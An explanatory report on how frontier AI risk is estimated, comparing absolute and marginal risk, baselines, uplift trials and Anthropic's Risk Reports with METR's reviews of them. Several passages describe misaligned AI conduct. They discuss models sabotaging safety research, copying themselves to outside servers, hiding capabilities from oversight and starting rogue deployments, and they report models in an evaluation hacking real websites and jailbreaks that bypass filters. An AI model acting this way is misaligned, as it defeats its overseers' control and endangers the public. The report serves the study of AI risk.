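# Absolute and Marginal Risk in Frontier AI Risk Estimates

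## What absolute and marginal risk measure

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess whether those models could help cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system escaping human control. They can state the result as an absolute risk or a marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total probability of a specified harm over a specified period. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in another situation, called the baseline. For the same model, the two figures can differ by a factor of ten or more and both be correct.

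Suppose a catastrophe would have a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year in a world without AI. With today's AI models in use, the chance is 1.1%, and it rises to 1.2% when a developer releases a new model. If asked how much risk there is, the developer could truthfully give at least three answers.

| Answer | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | nothing subtracted | absolute risk |
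| 0.7 percentage points | 1.2 − 0.5 | marginal risk against a world without AI |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.2 − 1.1 | marginal risk against the models already released |

None of these figures is quite what people usually mean by "the risk of the new model." The 1.2% includes 0.5 points unrelated to AI. The 0.7 points include 0.6 from models already in use before the release, some of which were made by other companies. The 0.1 points cover only what the release adds, but they leave out any risk from the developer's own earlier models.

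### Baselines, uplift and safeguards

The table follows the usage in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The brief defines marginal risk as the difference from a baseline and absolute risk as the total amount. A baseline can be real or hypothetical, and the brief lists several used in work on frontier AI: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date (for instance, with the models of 2023), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The invented case uses a no-AI baseline for the 0.7 points and an existing-models baseline for the 0.1 points.

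Uplift, which is easy to confuse with marginal risk, is the amount by which a model improves a person's success at a harmful task, compared with other tools. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 25 of 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from that figure requires several more quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of them: how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. A small uplift may add more risk than a large one if many more people would attempt the task.

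Risk figures also depend on whether they account for safeguards. Older safety-critical industries distinguish inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, from residual risk, the level that remains after them (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Suppose that the new model in the invented case would raise the yearly chance to 1.6% without safeguards, but filters on dangerous requests keep it to 1.2%. Against the existing-models baseline, the release then adds 0.5 points before safeguards and 0.1 after. A residual figure can therefore be absolute (1.2%) or marginal (0.1 points). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a first report on catastrophic risk in February 2026. The report assesses residual risk for the whole company, because it considers both the capabilities of Anthropic's systems and the company's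 measures against harm.

Such assessments are usually part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a "voluntary framework". Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025.

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which attach safeguards to something a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. These frameworks do not require anyone to estimate a probability. A risk threshold would instead state how likely and how severe a harm may be before the developer must act. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues accept much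 of that criticism but still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They recommend that companies also define risk thresholds and use them to help set the capability thresholds.

### What an estimate has to specify

A risk estimate of "1.2%" means very little without a stated harm, period and unit. Koessler and colleagues surveyed risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and they show how much difference the choice of harm, period or unit can make.

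The size of a risk estimate depends partly on which harms it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall allowance barely changed, since the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million, but someone who compared only the figures might think the rule had become more than three times looser. Similarly, an AI developer that reports only the risk of a biological attack will publish a smaller number than one that also counts other routes to mass death.

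The period matters in the same way. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. In the invented case, 1.2% a year comes to about 11.4% over a decade if the yearly chance stays constant (1 − 0.988¹⁰). Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle. But they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year window would miss the harm. They add that an estimate should say where the harm may occur, which for AI probably means anywhere, since the companies sell their services worldwide.

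It should also define what counts as causing the harm. At a minimum, the harm must pass the legal "but-for" test, meaning that it would not have occurred without the model. Koessler and colleagues think that this test alone is too broad, because a widely used technology contributes a little to a very large number of events. One remedy they suggest is to count only first-order effects, which would include an attack by someone who used the model but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.

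Finally, estimates differ in their unit, which can be one model, all the models of one developer, or the whole industry. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions add up, and that the developer's earlier models account for 0.2 of the 0.6 points that AI had added before the release. The new model then contributes 0.1 points, the developer's models together contribute 0.3 (its portfolio risk), and the industry's systems contribute 0.7 (the industry-wide risk). Someone who compares one company's 0.1 with another company's 0.3 may be comparing the risk from a single model with the risk from a whole portfolio.

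### Differences and ratios

A marginal risk can be a difference or a ratio, and the two give very different impressions. A rise from 1.1% to 1.2% is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or about 9%. A rise from 0.5% to 1.2% is an increase of 0.7 percentage points, or 140%.

Koessler and colleagues argue for expressing changes in risk as differences rather than ratios. They give the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With invented figures of a million deaths a year from one cause and twenty from another, a 5% rise means 50,000 more deaths from the first and one more from the second. Because a ratio leaves out the starting number, it can make a trivial change in a very rare danger look alarming (a doubling, from one in a million to two in a million) and a serious change in a common one look mild.

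Koessler and colleagues say that the increase in risk should be in "absolute, not relative, terms". They mean a difference in percentage points, which is still a marginal risk, not the whole probability. Early in their paper, they imagine a company accepting "a 0.01% increase in the risk" that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If that risk was 1% beforehand, the phrase could mean that it rises to 1.01% or to 1.0001%, and the second increase is a hundred times smaller. Their abstract avoids this ambiguity by using "percentage points".

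Researchers can sometimes measure ratios. An experiment may show that people succeed at a task twice as often with a model as without it, even if nobody knows how many such attempts there will be. Williams and colleagues similarly explain that marginal risk is generally easier to assess because a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probability of a catastrophe is uncertain. They note that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence from which to estimate that probability.

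But this advantage does not carry over to differences, because the increase in percentage points equals the baseline risk multiplied by one less than the ratio. Doubling a risk of 0.5% adds 0.5 points, while doubling a risk of 0.005% adds 0.005. A developer that wants to report marginal risk in points, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, therefore still has to estimate the baseline risk. They acknowledge in a footnote that where AI worsens an existing danger, setting a threshold for the increase requires estimating the baseline first.

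### Which measure to use, and the undefined baseline

Koessler and colleagues base the choice between absolute and marginal risk on the kind of danger. When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they think it will usually be preferable to look at marginal risk, meaning the increase. When AI creates a new danger, such as an AI system going rogue, they would look at absolute risk, meaning the total.

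The part of the advice about existing dangers is intuitive. Criminals attacked computer networks before language models existed, and withholding a model would not stop those attacks.

For a wholly new danger, the risk without AI is zero, so the increase over a world without AI equals the total. If the yearly chance in the invented case were instead 0% without AI, 0.6% with today's models and 0.7% after the release, the total would be 0.7% and the increase over no AI would be 0.7 points. The advice about new dangers rules out the answer of 0.1 points, the increase over today's models, which treats the 0.6% that AI has already created as part of the background.

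Sorting dangers into old and new will also sometimes be hard. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers without being told to is carrying out a cyberattack, which is an old danger, but it is also out of human control, which is a new one. A developer following the advice would use a different measure depending on which description it picked.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that the baseline is unsettled for many AI risks. It could be the level of risk with or without current AI systems. If it includes current systems, it might cover the company's own systems or only its competitors'. In the invented case, the developer's earlier models account for 0.2 percentage points of the 1.1% risk, so a baseline with only competitors' models is 0.9%. Measured from that baseline, the developer adds 0.3 percentage points, which is a fourth truthful answer to the original question.

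Koessler and colleagues are more worried about baselines that include models competitors have not yet released. Suppose a developer expects a rival to launch an equally dangerous model next month, and either launch alone would bring the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1.2%. If the baseline includes the rival's model, the developer's own model adds almost no risk. The rival can reason the same way. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the other to, and each could report a marginal risk close to zero while the chance of catastrophe rises. Koessler and colleagues do not say which baseline is right, only that it "needs to be clearly defined". Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found developers still using a mixture of baselines rather than a common one.

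### Who publishes estimates, and in what form

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so they did not have to produce a probability. Koessler and colleagues noted, before the European Union's AI Act came into force, that it calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of systemic risks. That wording presupposes some judgement of probability but does not explicitly require a number.

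Anthropic publishes its risk estimates mostly in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August grades claims with phrases such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used the same vocabulary in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreeing that catastrophic risks from the company's July models "were low".

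METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main finding, again qualitative, was that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning that they would run autonomously without human knowledge.

Verbal ratings may be the honest choice while the methods are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out open questions about how to do rigorous quantitative modelling at all. But nobody can subtract "very low" from "low", so the change in Anthropic's rating shows which way its estimate moved but not how far. Readers also can't tell whether METR's "low" stands for the same probability as Anthropic's.

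Numerical estimates come mainly from forecasters and individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a probability of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that his estimate covered the next decade.

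These figures differ in both harm and period, but those differences cannot explain the gap. Hubinger's number should be the smaller one, because the death of all humans is presumably a narrower event than an AI-related catastrophe, and a decade from 2026 ends well before 2050. Yet it is at least five times larger, so the disagreement is real. Both figures estimate absolute risk from AI as a whole, so neither can be compared with Anthropic's "low", which concerns the models of one company.

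## Whether one developer can estimate the total probability of catastrophe

A developer that wants to report absolute risk first has to decide which total to estimate. It could estimate the chance that a catastrophe happens anywhere in the world, from any cause, or only the chance that one happens through its own systems. It could also estimate what the total risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. Each total requires different information, and no company has everything it would need for any of them.

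### Three different totals

In the invented case, the AI industry accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the developer's own models account for 0.3 of those. Suppose two rivals contribute the other 0.4 equally. If both copied the developer's models and practices, each would contribute 0.3 points instead of 0.2, raising the industry's total to 0.9.

| Total | Invented case | What an estimate needs |
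|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe anywhere in the world | 1.2% | every developer's models and safeguards, dangers unrelated to AI, society's defences |
| Catastrophe through this developer's systems (portfolio risk) | 0.3 points | its own models, safeguards and internal use, and the behaviour of its customers and of would-be attackers |
| Catastrophe through the industry, if every developer matched this one | 0.9 points | the same, plus the number and size of developers and how their systems affect one another |

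A single company cannot estimate the worldwide total, because its rivals keep private much of what they know about their unreleased models and internal safeguards. It can better estimate its portfolio risk, since it can test its own models and read its own logs. But it knows less about how customers use its models than about how they are used inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged this in its February 2026 Risk Report about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It expected the outside users to include major governments and, in some cases, other frontier developers.

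The imaginary industry is easier to assess than the real one, because the developer can use its own records to fill the gaps in its knowledge of rivals. But the result may be far from the real industry-wide risk. In the invented case it is too high (0.9 points instead of 0.7), because the rivals are more careful than the developer. A developer that is more careful than its rivals would underestimate the risk.

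People estimating different totals can seem to disagree when they don't. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which CBS News reported, and Anthropic's estimate of "low" could both be right if most of the danger comes from other companies' systems or from models nobody has built yet.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

Nuclear and aerospace engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. For a nuclear plant, for example, analysts list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. They can then see where an extra safety measure would help most.

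*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this method for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start from the aspects of a system that could create hazards, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and the tools it can use. They trace causal chains from these to harm in society, estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The aim is to produce "quantified absolute risk estimates" that developers, evaluators and regulators can compare.

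In an example with invented numbers, a company wants to know the yearly chance that someone uses its model to cause a pandemic. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. It thinks that 5% of them would get past its safeguards, that 1% of those would produce a working weapon, and that 10% of the weapons would start a pandemic. Multiplying these gives 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year. The company also estimates a 0.01% yearly chance that the model sabotages safety research and a catastrophe follows. If the two scenarios are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is 1 − (0.999 × 0.9999), or about 0.11%.

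This figure is much less certain than it looks. If each of the four numbers in the pandemic scenario is three times too low, the true chance is 81 times higher, or about 8%. If each is three times too high, the chance is about 0.001%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so these are the extremes, but a company that published "0.11%" would still be overstating its precision. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, wherever historical data are scarce or missing.

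Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the method suits power grids better than AI. An engineer can divide a grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Neural networks do not divide up this way. A capable AI system may also fail in ways that nobody listed in advance, so they advise leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks.

### Anthropic's February 2026 ratings

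Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most detailed public attempt by a developer to judge both kinds of risk. In February, Anthropic rated four threats.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to an organisation's important systems | very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development that speeds up dangerous technology | very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | very low but not negligible |
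| Novel chemical or biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic committed to addressing two kinds of risk for each threat. The "marginal" risk was the risk from its own systems "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems". The "absolute" risk was the risk "industry-wide, if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". The "absolute" risk is therefore the total for a hypothetical industry, though a reader who saw the word without its definition could easily mistake it for the real industry-wide risk or the world total.

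In practice, Anthropic gave a single rating for sabotage and for weapons of known kinds. It described the rating as the marginal risk and added that it believed the rating also held for the absolute risk. In its overall assessment at the end of the report, it called the risks "low" for each threat without mentioning marginal or absolute risk.

A single rating can fit both Anthropic's marginal risk and the total risk from an imaginary industry of Anthropics if the label is broad enough. "Very low" might cover both 0.01% and 0.05%, for instance, so five equal developers could together pose five times the risk of one and still get the same rating. But if rivals released models that were just as useful to a bioterrorist, Anthropic's marginal risk would fall towards zero, since the attacker could use those models instead, while the risk from an industry of Anthropics would stay the same. A reader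 who sees one rating for both quantities cannot tell when they diverge in this way.

Anthropic's reasoning for its ratings resembles a probabilistic risk assessment but omits most of the probabilities. For novel weapons, Anthropic described a chain of events in which a well-resourced group tries to design such a weapon, succeeds, and then uses it or releases it by accident. It judged each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". For sabotage, it examined eight pathways, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research or copying itself to an outside server. For each pathway, it asked how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave, and graded the obstacles as weak, moderate or strong.

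Anthropic did give a number for one link in the chain for known weapons. The filters on its more capable models are supposed to block dangerous requests, and a "universal jailbreak" is a technique that gets around them for nearly any question in a field. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately.

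The rating for sabotage, on the other hand, depends on the overall probability of a global catastrophe, which Anthropic did not give. Sabotage can make a later catastrophe more likely, though it does not kill anyone directly. Anthropic said that it was prioritising cases in which sabotage would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50% or more. To convert that proportion into percentage points, Anthropic would first need to estimate the overall probability.

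### The August 2026 decomposition

In August, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour in the models under review, after accounting for whatever prevents that harm. This definition covers one developer's systems, with no baseline risk subtracted. Because it measures expected harm (probability multiplied by size), even an exact figure would not give the probability of catastrophe unless Anthropic also stated the size of the harm.

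Anthropic divided this total into three parts: harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. It then split the harm through the eight pathways by kind of misalignment. Some kinds are known, meaning that the company has reason to think they exist. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the calculation is:

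expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would the harm be prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm low | likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | expected harm low | likely |

For the parts outside this table, Anthropic argued separately that its eight pathways were sufficient and that the risk from engineered misalignment was low.

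The blogger thezvi calls the decomposition an "accounting identity" in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It is true by definition, because every misalignment is either known or unknown, but it helps only if someone can measure the terms. This criticism is fair, though it could also be made of any risk assessment that multiplies probabilities. The decomposition at least shows readers which judgements the conclusion depends on.

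Those judgements are not independent, which affects how their probabilities should be combined. Many of them rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning an ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic notes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the central claim is true. If it is true, pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% chance of existing, and 10% of the harm would get through. If it is false, those figures are 5% and 90%. The chance that misalignment exists and its harm gets through is then 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.46%, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which the claim is false. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages (0.59% × 18%) would give about 0.11%, less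 than a quarter of the right answer.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" for a related reason. According to thezvi, the individual claims supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. In a later document on its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. When risk means expected harm, a greater chance that the reassuring argument is wrong increases the risk.

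The two ratings may not measure quite the same thing, either. In February, Anthropic's description of the sabotage threat included "more innocent mistakes" by models in high-stakes situations. The August threat model excludes honest mistakes, according to thezvi, who thinks this leaves out much of what went wrong in recent incidents at OpenAI. The models under review had also changed between the two ratings.

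### Rare events, missing pathways and rivals

The most basic objection to all such estimates is that experience can hardly test them. Suppose language models have been in wide use for four years without causing a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only a yearly probability above about 53%, because at 53% there would still be about a 5% chance of four years without a catastrophe (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a yearly probability above 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, during which the models would have to stay the same. Near misses and laboratory tests provide more evidence than this, but they bear only on individual steps in the sequence of events that would lead to a catastrophe.

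Estimates can also miss a pathway altogether. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons filters had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. It revised its February risk rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". In February it had published seven ways an attacker might get persistent help from a model and redacted an eighth. None of the seven was a large body of unfiltered traffic. In a footnote, Anthropic considered periods when the filters might be down but expected them to be rare.

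The missing pathway in this case concerned the company's own operations, not exotic AI behaviour. This is a problem for the method, because a developer should know its own operations best. The claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour has the same problem. thezvi points out that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

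Thezvi also doubts that eight pathways can represent all the others. Anthropic argued in February that a strong case against each pathway would give fairly high assurance overall, because most routes to catastrophe would involve one of them or something similar. But the company designed its defences with those eight in mind. Thezvi suggests that a better test would use dangers the company had not prepared for.

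Finally, a developer may increase the risk from its rivals' systems. Anthropic acknowledged in February that other companies could train their models on the outputs of its own, learn from its methods or follow it into a profitable market. They might then build similar systems sooner and with weaker safeguards. Anthropic wasn't sure whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk overall, since doing so might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. It called these effects hard to quantify and "meaningful caveats" to its ratings. Portfolio risk leaves them out because the harm would come through another company's model. The total for the imaginary industry also leaves them out, because it assumes that every rival is as careful as Anthropic.

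### What outside reviewers can check

METR's reviews of several of these assessments show how quickly the basis for an estimate can change. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage concerned an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. As METR (2025) summarised it, one of the three general arguments was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than "tens of minutes of autonomous action". By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours. The first of the four general arguments that METR (2026) listed for that model was that models trained with Anthropic's current practices were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. Similar ratings can therefore rest on quite different evidence from one year to the next, and it is harder to verify that a model lacks bad intentions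 than that it lacks a skill.

METR (2026) published two reviews of February's section on automated research, one of the text it first received and one anticipating Anthropic's revisions. Readers can therefore see how the assessment changed during the review.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was narrower. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

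Reviewers who rely on a company's own evidence can test whether its conclusions follow from that evidence. They would have been unlikely to discover that filters were off for a group of contractors if the company had not noticed and recorded it. METR's agreement with Anthropic's "low" rating for automated research is therefore useful support, but not an independent measurement.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

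Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject these probabilities as a basis for policy. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar past events, but there are no such records for human extinction by AI. Scientists sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters use personal judgement and can show that they predict common events well, but nobody can check their skill on events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on numbers that reasonable people can reject.

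Wisakanto and colleagues agree that precise probabilities are unavailable, but they think that structured estimates in broad bands still allow "reasoned analysis". If assessors write down every assumption, a critic who rejects the total can say which step is wrong. This partly meets the demand for reasons that others can examine, but it does not show that the bands are correct. That would take the kind of track record that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

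Another reply is that a decision to go ahead also relies on a judgement of probability. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", based on its view that the risks were low. If probabilities of catastrophe are too unreliable to justify restricting a company, they are also too unreliable to show that its activities are worth the risk. Using words instead of numbers does not solve this, since "low" has to mean something before anyone can weigh it against a benefit.

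The objection applies most strongly to estimates of total worldwide risk, and much less to estimates for individual steps on the way to a catastrophe. A company can measure how often a working jailbreak is available, or how often monitors catch a planted act of sabotage, and publish figures that others can show to be wrong. Estimates of how many capable people want to cause a pandemic are mostly guesswork. A policymaker could reasonably rely on the measurements while giving little weight to the total probability calculated by multiplying the estimates for every step.

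### Whether marginal estimates avoid these problems

A developer measuring marginal risk doesn't have to estimate dangers that are the same with and without its model, because they cancel out. If a new model opens a separate route to catastrophe, its developer can estimate the risk that route adds without knowing whether the other dangers in the world total 0.5% or 5%.

Marginal estimates still have most of the other problems. The added route depends on its own chain of rare events with no historical record. Overlooked pathways also do not cancel out when they run through the developer's own systems. A marginal estimate would have missed Anthropic's contractor conversations, just as an absolute one did.

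Marginal estimates also require knowledge of the baseline, which is especially hard to observe when it consists of other developers' systems. In the pandemic scenario, attackers using the company's model have a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year. If 90% of those who succeed could have done so with a rival's model, the company adds about 0.01 percentage points to the world's annual risk. If only 10% could have, it adds about 0.09 points. The correct figure depends on how good the rivals' models and safeguards are, which the company may know little about. A no-AI baseline avoids that question but requires an estimate of how often attackers would succeed without AI.

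Williams and colleagues are right that comparisons are often easier than totals when researchers can run them as experiments. But Anthropic's definition of marginal risk requires comparing the real world with one in which only its rivals' systems exist, and no experiment can do that. Anthropic's "absolute" risk is artificial, but estimating it does not require knowing how good rivals' safeguards are. A developer with good records of its own safeguards may therefore be able to defend an estimate of its portfolio risk better than an estimate of the risk it adds to everyone else's.

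## Measuring added risk against a world without AI

To measure marginal risk against a world without AI, a developer has to estimate how often people would cause the same harm with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline and gives the technology of 2023 as an example. It contrasts this with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the models already available. Comparisons with a pre-AI baseline became prominent in AI policy in 2023 and 2024, during a dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights.

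### The dispute over open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor this or take the model back.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-2 language models in stages during 2019, partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation, and found no evidence of misuse during that period. But after the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion published its weights in August 2022, users quickly got around the filters against sexual content, and pornographic images resembling real people spread online. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked soon after the company had offered them to researchers, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive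 in protest. Other critics warned that open language models could help people make biological weapons.

Defenders of open models replied that much of the dangerous information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues generalized this reply by asking how much risk an open model adds "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". A world without AI is only one of the baselines their question allows. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers also recommended comparing open models with both closed models and older technologies. Some laws have since adopted a version of the defenders' reply by excluding harms that rely on publicly available information.

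An assessor answers the question for a given kind of misuse in six steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to two cases and got very different results.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
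| 2. Existing risk without open models | attackers already have automated tools | people already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| 3. Existing defences | layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | online platforms remove images |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | no known case of successful malicious use | many real incidents, and non-experts can now do it |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | defenders can use the same models | restricting the models is mostly infeasible, restricting distribution is feasible |
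| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | defenders keep better access to the best tools | people will go on misusing models already released |
| Marginal risk in February 2024 | low | considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. The study of biological weapons identified the threat clearly but did not analyse how someone could carry out such an attack without a language model, or compare the model's answers with what the same person could find online. The study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing that propaganda through fake accounts that evade moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is probably the larger expense.

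They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Six studies had failed to demonstrate a marginal risk, which does not show that there was none. The two are easy to confuse, and the "low" rating for software flaws relied partly on an absence of known cases. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that real attackers had begun using language models to find such flaws, though not necessarily open models.

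*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to a 2024 article, led by Bommasani, that called for research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of danger and for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues find the research goal too vague to tell when it has been met. They also point out that companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They would rather begin with rules that force companies to produce evidence, which would help with the fourth step of the framework. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether marginal risk is worth measuring than about what governments should do before anyone has measured it.

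### How an uplift trial works

Experiments can supply some of that evidence. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group, which stands in for the world without AI, can use the internet. The other group can also use an AI model. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare their scores. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation on average, so if the group with the model scores higher by more than chance would produce, that is evidence that the model helped.

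The first trials found little added risk. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. RAND's trial had only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues cited both results to support their doubts about biological risk.

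By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The AI group used leading models from three companies, without the usual safety filters.

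The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Chance could easily produce that gap, but the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

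Computer-based trials have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted difficult written and coding problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI models. The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but the range it gives with that figure is for an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the rounded figures, accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with AI models, a rise of 12 percentage points.

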